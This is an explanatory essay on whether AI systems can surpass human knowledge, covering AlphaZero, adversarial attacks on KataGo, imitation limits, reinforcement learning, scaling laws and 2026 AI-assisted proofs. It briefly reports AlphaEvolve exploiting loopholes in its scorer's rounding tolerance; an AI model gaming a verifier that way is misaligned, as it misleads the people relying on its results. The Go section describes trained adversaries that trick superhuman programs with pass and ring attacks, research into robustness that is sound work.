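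McGrath and colleagues took human concepts that a conventional program can calculate, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen, and tested whether a simple formula could recover them from the internal activity of AlphaZero's network. Many were recoverable from the trained network but not from one with random parameters. They typically became recoverable after about 32,000 training steps. This method shows only that the information is present, not that AlphaZero uses it to choose moves.

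The network matched human ideas only in part. As AlphaZero became stronger, its network's activity agreed less with Stockfish's handwritten measure of threats. McGrath and colleagues also examined positions in which the formula recovered from the network strongly disagreed with Stockfish's evaluation. In all 12 where the formula's score was much more favourable to White than Stockfish's, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation scores the position before the capture, so the network may have been accounting for the capture in advance.

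In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) later investigated whether the best human players could still learn anything about chess from AlphaZero. They compared the lines of play that AlphaZero chose with inferior lines from the same search, looked for patterns in the network's activity that distinguished the two, and treated each pattern as a possible concept.

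They then tested whether each concept was teachable by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of it and checking whether that version chose better moves in new examples. This test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They removed 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not express them better than human games did.

Four grandmasters attempted puzzles based on 13 of the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts, without being told what the concepts were. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but keeps their individual results anonymous.

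| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before studying and 47% afterwards. Results improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. Provoking a weakness is an old idea, but the grandmaster had not thought to use it this way.

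The study is encouraging but small. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept and acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty and that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games would have helped separate these explanations. A solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's choice. According to the earlier version, the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

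### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, drew a general conclusion from cases like these in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge into AI systems because it helps in the short term and is satisfying. In his view, the gains eventually level off, and a more general method that can use more compute overtakes these systems. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale this way. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

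Deep Blue fits the pattern only partly, because it combined enormous search with thousands of handwritten features. Later chess programs fit it better. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a neural network to evaluate positions, and later removed the handwritten evaluation.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. People still design the networks and prepare the training data, and for image recognition they build in the assumption that an object is the same object wherever it appears in the picture. Brooks added that the growth in computing power Sutton relied on was slowing.

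Go programs provide some support for Brooks. KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, learns by self-play like AlphaZero, but Wu added inputs that describe certain tactical situations and extra training targets, such as which player will own each point on the board. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) reports that changes of this kind made KataGo several orders of magnitude more efficient than earlier programs. Knowledge of a game can therefore greatly reduce the compute needed, even if a program with enough compute could do without that knowledge. For anyone with a limited budget, this substantially qualifies the bitter lesson.

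Sutton has since put more weight on learning from experience. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, argued that AI systems will need to learn mainly from their own interactions with the world. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that year, Sutton hesitated to call language models a clear case of the bitter lesson, because they use enormous compute but also absorb much human knowledge.

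### What games provide

AlphaZero's method works so well partly because board games are unusually suited to it. The search requires the position that follows each move, which the rules of chess specify exactly. Training requires a vast number of complete games, which take only computing time to produce, and the result of each game, which the rules also determine.

A chemist looking for a drug has none of these advantages. There is no rulebook for how a new molecule will act in the body, and a clinical trial can take years. Even when it ends, people may disagree about whether the benefits outweigh the side effects. A program that learned from a fast but inaccurate simulation of the body could become extremely good at finding drugs that cure simulated patients but may not help real ones.

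Some of these requirements can be relaxed. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, learned its own model of how a game unfolds and used that model instead of the rules to search for moves. Other programs have beaten professionals at poker, where players can't see each other's cards. But all these programs could still easily play huge numbers of practice games, and they had a clear score. Their record is strong evidence that a machine can surpass its makers when it has both, but much weaker evidence about tasks that offer neither.

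### Simple attacks on superhuman Go programs

Even in Go, a program can be far stronger than any human on average and still have serious weaknesses. Wang and colleagues looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training another program, an adversary, to play against a fixed copy of it. The adversary could use KataGo's network to predict its replies, and it learned to beat KataGo without learning to play Go well.

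Their first successful adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The researchers blocked this trick and trained a new adversary with about 14% of KataGo's training compute. The new adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

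KataGo lost less often to the adversary when it searched more, but it still lost most games. Search is measured in visits, the number of times the program explores a continuation before it moves. At 4,096 visits a move, KataGo plays well above the best human level, yet the adversary won 97.3% of games against it. At ten million visits, which can take more than an hour a move on a powerful home computer, the adversary still won 72%.

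Amateur players easily beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs. Elo ratings cannot represent this circle because they give each player a single strength.

People can use the ring attack too. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned it from the adversary's games and, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would normally make a professional certain to win. Other people have used the attack against several other leading programs. The attack works by playing against an opponent's known habits instead of an ideal opponent, which Wiener had pointed out in 1960 was a reasonable way to play.

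In December 2022, KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions where the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after more training, the adversary used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against the defended program at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence further, along with two others. For one of these, they trained a version of KataGo over nine rounds. In each round, an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo learned to resist it. KataGo became good at beating the adversaries it had met, but new ones still defeated it.

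| Defended program | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | giving away stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | ring, newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | ring, final-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |

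In the attack at the top of the table, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits, so every program in the table was playing above human level. The adversary that won 81% of its games had used less than 5% as much compute as its opponent.

For the remaining defence, the researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The new program reached professional strength but also lost to ring attacks, so the type of network is probably not the cause of the weakness.

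The defences did make attacks take more computing power, and Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might eventually make them impractical. But each time the shape of the ring changed, KataGo had to learn to recognise the danger again, whereas human players find the variations about equally easy to handle. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only opponents that misjudge rings in the same way has little chance to discover the mistake.

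## Are models trained on human writing limited to what humans know?

AlphaZero passed the best human players partly because it was not trained to copy them. By contrast, developers first train the language models behind today's chatbots to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, most of which people wrote. A modern form of the specification argument holds that, although nobody writes out the rules such a model follows, it learns by imitating people and so should end up about as able as they are. On this view, more compute would make the imitation more exact and then stop helping.

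### A proof of the limit

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a version of this argument. In their setting, k experts answer questions, and a model learns to predict the answers without knowing which expert gave which. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the answer an expert actually chose. The minimum comes when the model's probabilities equal the experts' average:

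f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x)

Here fᵢ(y|x) is the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x. A model that draws its answers from f̄ gets, on average, the mean of the experts' scores. A mean can't exceed the largest number in it, so at least one expert does as well as the model or better. This is true even if the learner has unlimited data and can represent any pattern, so a bigger computer would not help.

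The proof assumes that the model draws its answers in exactly the proportions it learned and that every expert is equally likely to answer every question, but neither has to be true in practice.

### Outvoting the mistakes

Suppose ten chess players face the same position. Each finds the best move 60% of the time and otherwise makes one of several different mistakes. A model that imitates them exactly also finds the best move 60% of the time. But if it always plays the move it assigns the highest probability, it finds the best move every time.

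A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its answers. At a temperature of 1, the model draws from its probabilities unchanged, and as the temperature approaches zero, it settles on the most probable answer. Zhang and colleagues show that a low temperature amounts to a majority vote among the players the model learned from. The majority can also be wrong, so if 60% of the players fall for the same trap, the low-temperature model makes that mistake every time.

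"Transcendence: Generative Models Can Outperform The Experts That Train Them" defines transcendence as a model outperforming every expert in its data. It proves that low-temperature sampling produces transcendence exactly when the experts' most popular answers score higher than the best single expert. This condition holds for a lone expert who knows the right answers but sometimes slips at random. It also holds for a group in which each expert knows one area and guesses elsewhere, provided the test covers more than one area.

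The researchers started with about a billion games that people had played on the website Lichess in 2023. They trained three models to predict the next character in the written record of the moves, one on games by players rated up to 1000, one up to 1300 and one up to 1500, on a scale similar to Elo. They never showed the models a board or gave them the rules. Each model then played 100 games against Stockfish at each of three settings, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

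At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. At high temperatures, they did not outplay the people they learned from. Most of the gain came from a small share of positions where one blunder can decide a game. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them at any temperature, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its less diverse data. So voting raised the models that imitated weak players only to a modest level; the weakest Stockfish setting in the test was rated 1552.

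In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a network of facts about fictional people and places. They trained GPT-2, a small older model from OpenAI, on paragraphs produced by simulated experts, who each believed some of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts who each got only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because the experts' true beliefs agreed while their false ones were scattered over many answers.

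Real misconceptions are less scattered, because people who know little about a subject often share the same wrong idea. A model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know, because lawyers then write most of the text on law. Abreu and colleagues prove for two experts that this works only if the expert who writes more about a question also tends to answer it better.

They also describe a way for a model to reach answers that none of the experts had. Suppose one writer knows only where a composer was born, and another knows only which river runs through that town. A model that has learned both facts and how to chain facts together can name the river in the composer's birthplace, which neither writer could do.

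An imitator can therefore outperform each of the people it imitates. But in these studies, the correct answers, or pieces of them, were already in the data. When the data contain an answer only in a very remote sense, a model needs some way to check whether its attempts are correct.

### Search with a verifier

A verifier is a procedure that checks whether an answer is right, such as a proof checker or a program's tests. If a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of solving it at least once in 5,000 attempts. A verifier picks out the correct answer even if no person would have thought of it, whereas a majority vote might miss it among thousands of wrong ones.

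AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works on this principle. The user supplies a program to improve and a second program that scores the results. Google's language model Gemini proposes changes to the code. AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version, keeps the better ones, and includes some of them in Gemini's prompt for the next round. The program can improve this way even if most of Gemini's proposals are bad.

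AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or grids of numbers, that takes 48 multiplications and uses complex numbers. The ordinary method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. Anyone can confirm the new method by multiplying out its formulas. DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. The system matched the best known result in about three quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth.

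A search like this finds whatever the verifier rewards. When Terence Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems later in 2025, they found it was very good at exploiting loopholes in the scoring, such as a tolerance for rounding errors.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Unlike AlphaEvolve, reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, using the verifier's score for each attempt at a problem. Developers have relied heavily on this method since 2024, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches the model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve with a lucky attempt.

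Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University argued for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared models before and after such training using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. In an invented example that shows why k matters, the base model has a 5% chance per attempt on each of 80 problems and no chance on another 20. The trained model always solves 60 of the 100 and never solves the rest.

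| Attempts per problem | Base model solves | Trained model solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 60 |
| 10 | 32 | 60 |
| 100 | 80 | 60 |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of models, on tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained models did much better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. They concluded that the training made models use good lines of reasoning more often, but that the models gained no new ones and even lost some. Models did gain new ones when they learned from a stronger model's solutions.

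Lucky guesses might explain part of this. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition that researchers often use as a test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' solutions and found valid reasoning among them, so guessing is not the whole explanation. Xumeng Wen and colleagues later counted an attempt as successful only if the answer was right and another language model judged the reasoning correct. On that measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on competition problems even after many attempts.

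A different reply is that the training had been too short and too narrow. For *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. The trained model solved some puzzles that the original had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests, though, success over many attempts fell, as in the Tsinghua study. The original model had also already learned from a much stronger model's solutions, which may have given it more to build on than an ordinary base model has.

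Experiments with invented tasks give the clearest evidence, because the researchers know exactly what the model has seen. Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model some meaningless operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. The model could then handle longer combinations that it had never practised. In December 2025 Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue reported that reinforcement learning produced real gains when the model had 128 attempts at each problem, but only if earlier training had left room for improvement and the problems were just beyond what the model could already do. These conditions would explain why studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities.

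Part of the dispute also depends on how many attempts a model can be allowed before it no longer counts as already able to solve a problem. A language model gives every token some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any proof. If a proof is 1,000 tokens long and the model gives each correct token a probability of one half, it would need about 10³⁰¹ attempts. It would be odd to say that this model can already find the proof, and training that cut the number to ten would have added something, even on a strict reading of pass@k. The Tsinghua objection is strong at 128 attempts, but it weakens as the problems get harder and the number of attempts exceeds what anyone could run.

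### Unfamiliar games and open problems

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small game-like environments without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best language model scored 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The foundation verified both scores. They are hard to explain as recall, although developers may well have trained their models on similar games. They don't show a model outperforming people.

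Mathematics offers better evidence that models can go beyond what people know, because an open problem has no known solution. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, a language model first resolved a somewhat famous open problem in May 2026, when OpenAI announced a result on Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

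A much bigger announcement followed on 8 September, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven problems, including one about these equations. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* explains that mathematicians have known since 1934 that the equations have solutions, but not whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. OpenAI's proof describes a flow that doesn't stay smooth, in which a vortex spirals in towards a point and stretches along its axis until the speed becomes infinite after a finite time. A smooth outside force drives the fluid, which one version of the official problem allows.

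Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the proof under the direction of mathematicians at OpenAI. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task on its own. The public can't use the model that these agents ran on. The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI figures showing that the agents took about 88 hours, sent each other 2.7 million messages and wrote some 130 billion tokens, or about 13 million per agent. It is unclear how much using so many agents helped, since the futurist Ramez Naam argues that extra agents soon add little on hard problems.

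GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical arguments as code. A small program called the kernel checks every step against a few logical axioms. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a written proof and the Lean version. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can run the check and verify the mathematics without having to trust OpenAI.

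People still have to rely on OpenAI's account of how its agents found the proof. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians, and *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations. If the agents had started from other people's unpublished ideas, they would have gone less far beyond human knowledge. OpenAI acknowledges that it began the effort after hearing rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved. Even such a rumour is useful, because it suggests which problems are within reach.

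In October OpenAI released hundreds more results from the same unreleased model. It counted 722 manuscripts, while Understanding AI counts 706 significant results.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function takes in a complex number and returns another. Its zeros, the inputs for which it returns zero, determine how much the number of primes below a given point differs from a simple estimate. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros lie on one vertical line, apart from a set that is easy to list. Computers had confirmed this for trillions of zeros, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* recounts. But there are infinitely many, so checking them one by one could not have settled the question, however much computing power was used.

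On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, its model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. Few people had expected it. Forecasters with strong records had given a 10% chance that another prize problem would be solved by the end of the year.

Eight days earlier the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any proof that someone claims to have checked in Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber* summarises them: whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four in the proof's favour. Experts had already vetted the statement, which was part of Mathlib,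 Lean's standard mathematics library. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the one in Mathlib. Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof, and two of those checkers have been proved unable to accept a false proof.

This unusually thorough check was possible only because Lean exists. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that the code is far too long for any person to read. Not all of the other results had reached the same stage by early December.

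| Result | Formal check | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI, September) | Public Lean proof that anyone can run | Publication, and acceptance by mathematicians |
| OpenAI's manuscripts (October) | Lean proofs for many | OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors |
| Navier–Stokes without an outside force (Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, November) | None by outsiders two days after its release | Release of a numerical certificate that the proof needs |
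| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude, November) | Certified by the Lean and Mathlib communities | An explanation that people can follow |

The Clay Mathematics Institute has been cautious about all of them. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) called that problem "apparently" settled, and its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) still referred to "claims" about it, while accepting that Alpöge's proof had passed formal verification. This caution is partly due to the institute's rules. According to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*, a solution needs publication, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance before the institute considers a prize.

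Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* describes how Alpöge and Claude divided the work on the Riemann proof. Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. He admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his own summary of them might make no sense. Claude was far from working without people, but the result is incompatible with the claim that it had only what people gave it, because the person who knew the project best could not have written those steps and did not fully understand them afterwards.

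Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil released a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, people could prove the hypothesis without AI in 2026, although they may not have found Claude's route to it.

A defender of the specification argument can reply that the theorem follows from axioms that people wrote down. That is true, but the best reply to every chess opening also follows from rules that people wrote down, and people can write rules without knowing everything that follows from them. This leaves open whether models can do as well when they have no way to determine which answer is right.

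### Work that no program can check

Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether it explains anything. Mathematicians wanted both from a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. James Maynard, a leading number theorist at Oxford, told reporters that he was 98 or 99% certain of the proof. Yet *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times Australia, 2026) reports that he found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that no human fully understands it. No program can check whether a proof contains an idea that people could use elsewhere, so training can't reward such ideas the way it rewards correct answers.

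Research in most fields depends on judgments of this kind. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

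Two cases are very few, and the judges may have been harder to please because they had already answered the same questions in their own way. But we would expect this pattern if training has improved models most on work that computers can check, such as code. Nobody has a test for whether an experiment was worth doing. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

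Success in one kind of task may carry over to others. A model that learns from mathematics to notice its own mistakes could do the same with a wedding budget. How far such habits transfer is an open question, and the results from 2026 are too uneven for proofs alone to settle it.

### Learning from experience

Silver and Sutton want to get around the shortage of verifiers by checking models' outputs against what happens in the world. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that models have already absorbed most high-quality human text, and that imitation can't yield discoveries beyond human understanding. As an example of going beyond imitation, they cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker.

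They also object to training that relies on human ratings. A person who rates a cake recipe by reading it can reward only recipes that look good to that person. Someone who bakes the cake and eats it can discover that a recipe no expert would have chosen is better. They make the same point about reasoning. A machine that had copied human thought 1,000 years ago might have explained the physical world in religious terms, and one that copied it 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. To get from one theory to the next, people had to make predictions, run experiments and observe the results.

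Silver and Sutton therefore propose agents that act over months or years and learn from measurable consequences. A health assistant might learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a teaching assistant from exam results. In principle, this would remove the imitation limit, because the consequences of an action don't depend on what people believe. The difficulty is choosing what to measure. An assistant that learns to raise exam results may prepare students for the exam without teaching them the subject, much as Wiener's bottle factory produced bottles that nobody wanted. Silver and Sutton suggest that users could correct the goal as the agent learns, which would bring back human judgment at the level of the goal.

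### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models are the wrong kind of system for reaching human-level intelligence. One of his arguments is that errors accumulate. If each token has a probability e of making the answer irrecoverably wrong, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is one in a thousand, that probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and less than 0.005% for 10,000.

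LeCun's formula is right, but the assumption that errors are irrecoverable fails when a model can check its work and try again. If each line of Alpöge's proof had carried even a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal mistake, the whole proof would have had about one chance in 24 million of being correct. But Lean rejects faulty steps, and whoever wrote them can replace them. The calculation is more worrying for long tasks where mistakes go unnoticed.

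LeCun's argument about data is stronger. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in some 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes. A large language model learns from roughly the same amount of data in text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. Much of what a child sees is repetitive, but LeCun considers this an advantage, because repetition lets a learner discover how objects move and what happens when someone pushes them. People rarely write such things down, since readers already know them.

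Many recent models also learn from images and video, so the contrast with text is less sharp than it was. LeCun replies that the method has to change along with the data. He wants systems that predict the consequences of actions in an abstract form, without guessing every word or pixel, and use those predictions to plan. Proofs in number theory are poor evidence against him, because they require almost no knowledge of how physical objects behave. A better test would be whether a household robot can clear a table in a kitchen it has never seen. LeCun expects machines to do that eventually, so he also rejects the specification argument.

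## How much ability does more computing power buy?

Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared decades of results in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration with the computing power behind them. Growth in computing power accounted for 49% to 94% of the improvement, depending on the field. But each further gain of the same size required multiplying the computing power again. These are correlations, and programmers also improved their methods over the same years, so some of the improvement attributed to computing power may be due to better methods.

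A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves. Alpha-beta pruning can at best reduce these to an effective six, roughly the square root of 35. A program must therefore examine about six times as many positions to look one half-move further ahead, and about 1,300 times as many to look four half-moves further.

Weather forecasting has a similar problem. A forecasting program divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how the air in each box changes from one moment to the next. Halving each box's length, width and height gives eight times as many boxes. The program must also take time steps half as long, so the work grows sixteenfold. Halving the dimensions again brings the work to 256 times the original.

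Robert Marks takes this reasoning to its extreme in Mind Matters' *Moore or Less*, arguing that faster computers help search only marginally. He counts the training of neural networks as search. Suppose a computer needs a year to search every combination of 100,000 bits. A computer twice as fast can search 100,001 bits in the same time, because each extra bit doubles the number of combinations. A trillionfold increase in speed adds only about 40 bits.

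Marks's arithmetic is right, but it describes a program that tries every combination. Training instead calculates, for every parameter at once, which direction of change would reduce the error, and adjusts each one slightly in that direction. If training had to try every combination, nobody could have trained even a small network. Marks's example also leaves out the value of an extra step of search, which in chess can save a queen.

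### Training or search

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured under controlled conditions how playing strength grows with training compute. He trained AlphaZero-type programs to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 cells. Programs with very little training played about as badly as random players. Beyond a certain amount of training, Elo ratings rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in compute, until the ratings leveled off near perfect play.

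Each extra row and column added to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. If that pattern continued, perfect play on a 19 × 19 board would take about 280 million times as much compute as on a 9 × 9 board.

Jones also found that training compute and inference compute can replace each other. A program with ten times as much training could play equally well with about one fifteenth as much search per move. This exchange stops when the program no longer searches and just plays the network's first choice. Whether it is more economical to add training or search depends on how often the program will run, because a developer pays for training once but for search at every move.

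Whether these returns are diminishing depends on the scale used to measure ability, as chess ratings show. Each Elo point takes more compute than the one before. But if strength is measured by the odds of winning, it grows more than proportionally, because ten times the compute adds 500 points, which multiplies the odds by about 18. On both scales, returns flatten near perfect play.

### The scaling law for language models

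Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) published the best-known formula for language models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

to the results. The terms mean the following:

- **L** is the model's average error in predicting the next token of text it has not seen. It is the same cross-entropy that training minimises.
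- **E** is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Text is partly unpredictable, since a sentence that begins "My favourite colour is" can end in many ways. The fit gave E = 1.69.
- **A/N^α** is the error due to the model's limited size. N is the number of parameters, and the fit gave A = 406 and α = 0.34.
- **B/D^β** is the error due to limited training. D is the number of tokens in the training text, and the fit gave B = 411 and β = 0.28.

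The last two terms together are the reducible error. For a well-balanced model, halving both terms is the way to halve this error with the least compute. That takes 2^(1/0.34), or 7.7, times as many parameters and 2^(1/0.28), or 11.9, times as many tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so the developer needs about 90 times as much compute.

The team's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives these figures for Chinchilla and two larger models:

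| Compute, compared with Chinchilla | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.25 | 1.94 |
| 90 | 540 billion | 17 trillion | 0.12 | 1.81 |
| 8,300 | 4.1 trillion | 200 trillion | 0.06 | 1.75 |

An error of 1.94 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about seven equally likely tokens, and an error of 1.69 to choosing among five or six. Under this formula, no amount of compute reduces the error below 1.69.

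In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI reconstructed Hoffmann's data from a published chart and fitted the formula again. They got exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37. With those exponents, halving the reducible error takes about 50 times the compute instead of 90. Their estimate of the floor, E, was 1.82, which is higher than the total error the original fit predicts for a model with 90 times Chinchilla's compute. Both teams estimated the floor by extending a curve, and no model in the data was near it. The data therefore support the finding that error falls ever more slowly much better than they support either estimate of the floor.

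### From prediction error to ability

A small drop in average error can accompany a large gain in ability, because most tokens are easy to predict and a few matter a great deal. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a hard calculation, and a model's probability for the right answer rises from 1% to 90%. The model has learned to do the calculation, but its average error has fallen by less than 0.0005.

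Long tasks produce the same effect, because errors accumulate in the way LeCun describes. If a task has 100 steps and mistakes can't be corrected, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in 0.6% of attempts. At 99% accuracy it succeeds in 37% of attempts, and at 99.9% it succeeds in 90%. Someone who looked only at finished tasks would think the model had suddenly gained a new ability, although it had improved smoothly.

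Prediction error is still related to ability. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found that models of different sizes but equal prediction error scored about the same on a range of tests. On some of the tests, models did no better than chance until their error fell below a threshold. So a developer could use Hoffmann's formula to forecast a larger model's error quite well and still not know what the model would be able to do. Developers now also give models further training that doesn't involve predicting ordinary text, and the formula does not cover it.

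### Reinforcement learning levels off

For reinforcement learning, Devvrit Khatri and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar formula in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, an hour of work by one AI chip. The share of problems that a model solved followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^b)

Here R₀ is the share the model solves before this training, R_max is the ceiling, C is the compute used, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and b sets how steep the curve is. In an invented example, a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with C_mid at 1,000 GPU-hours and b equal to 1.

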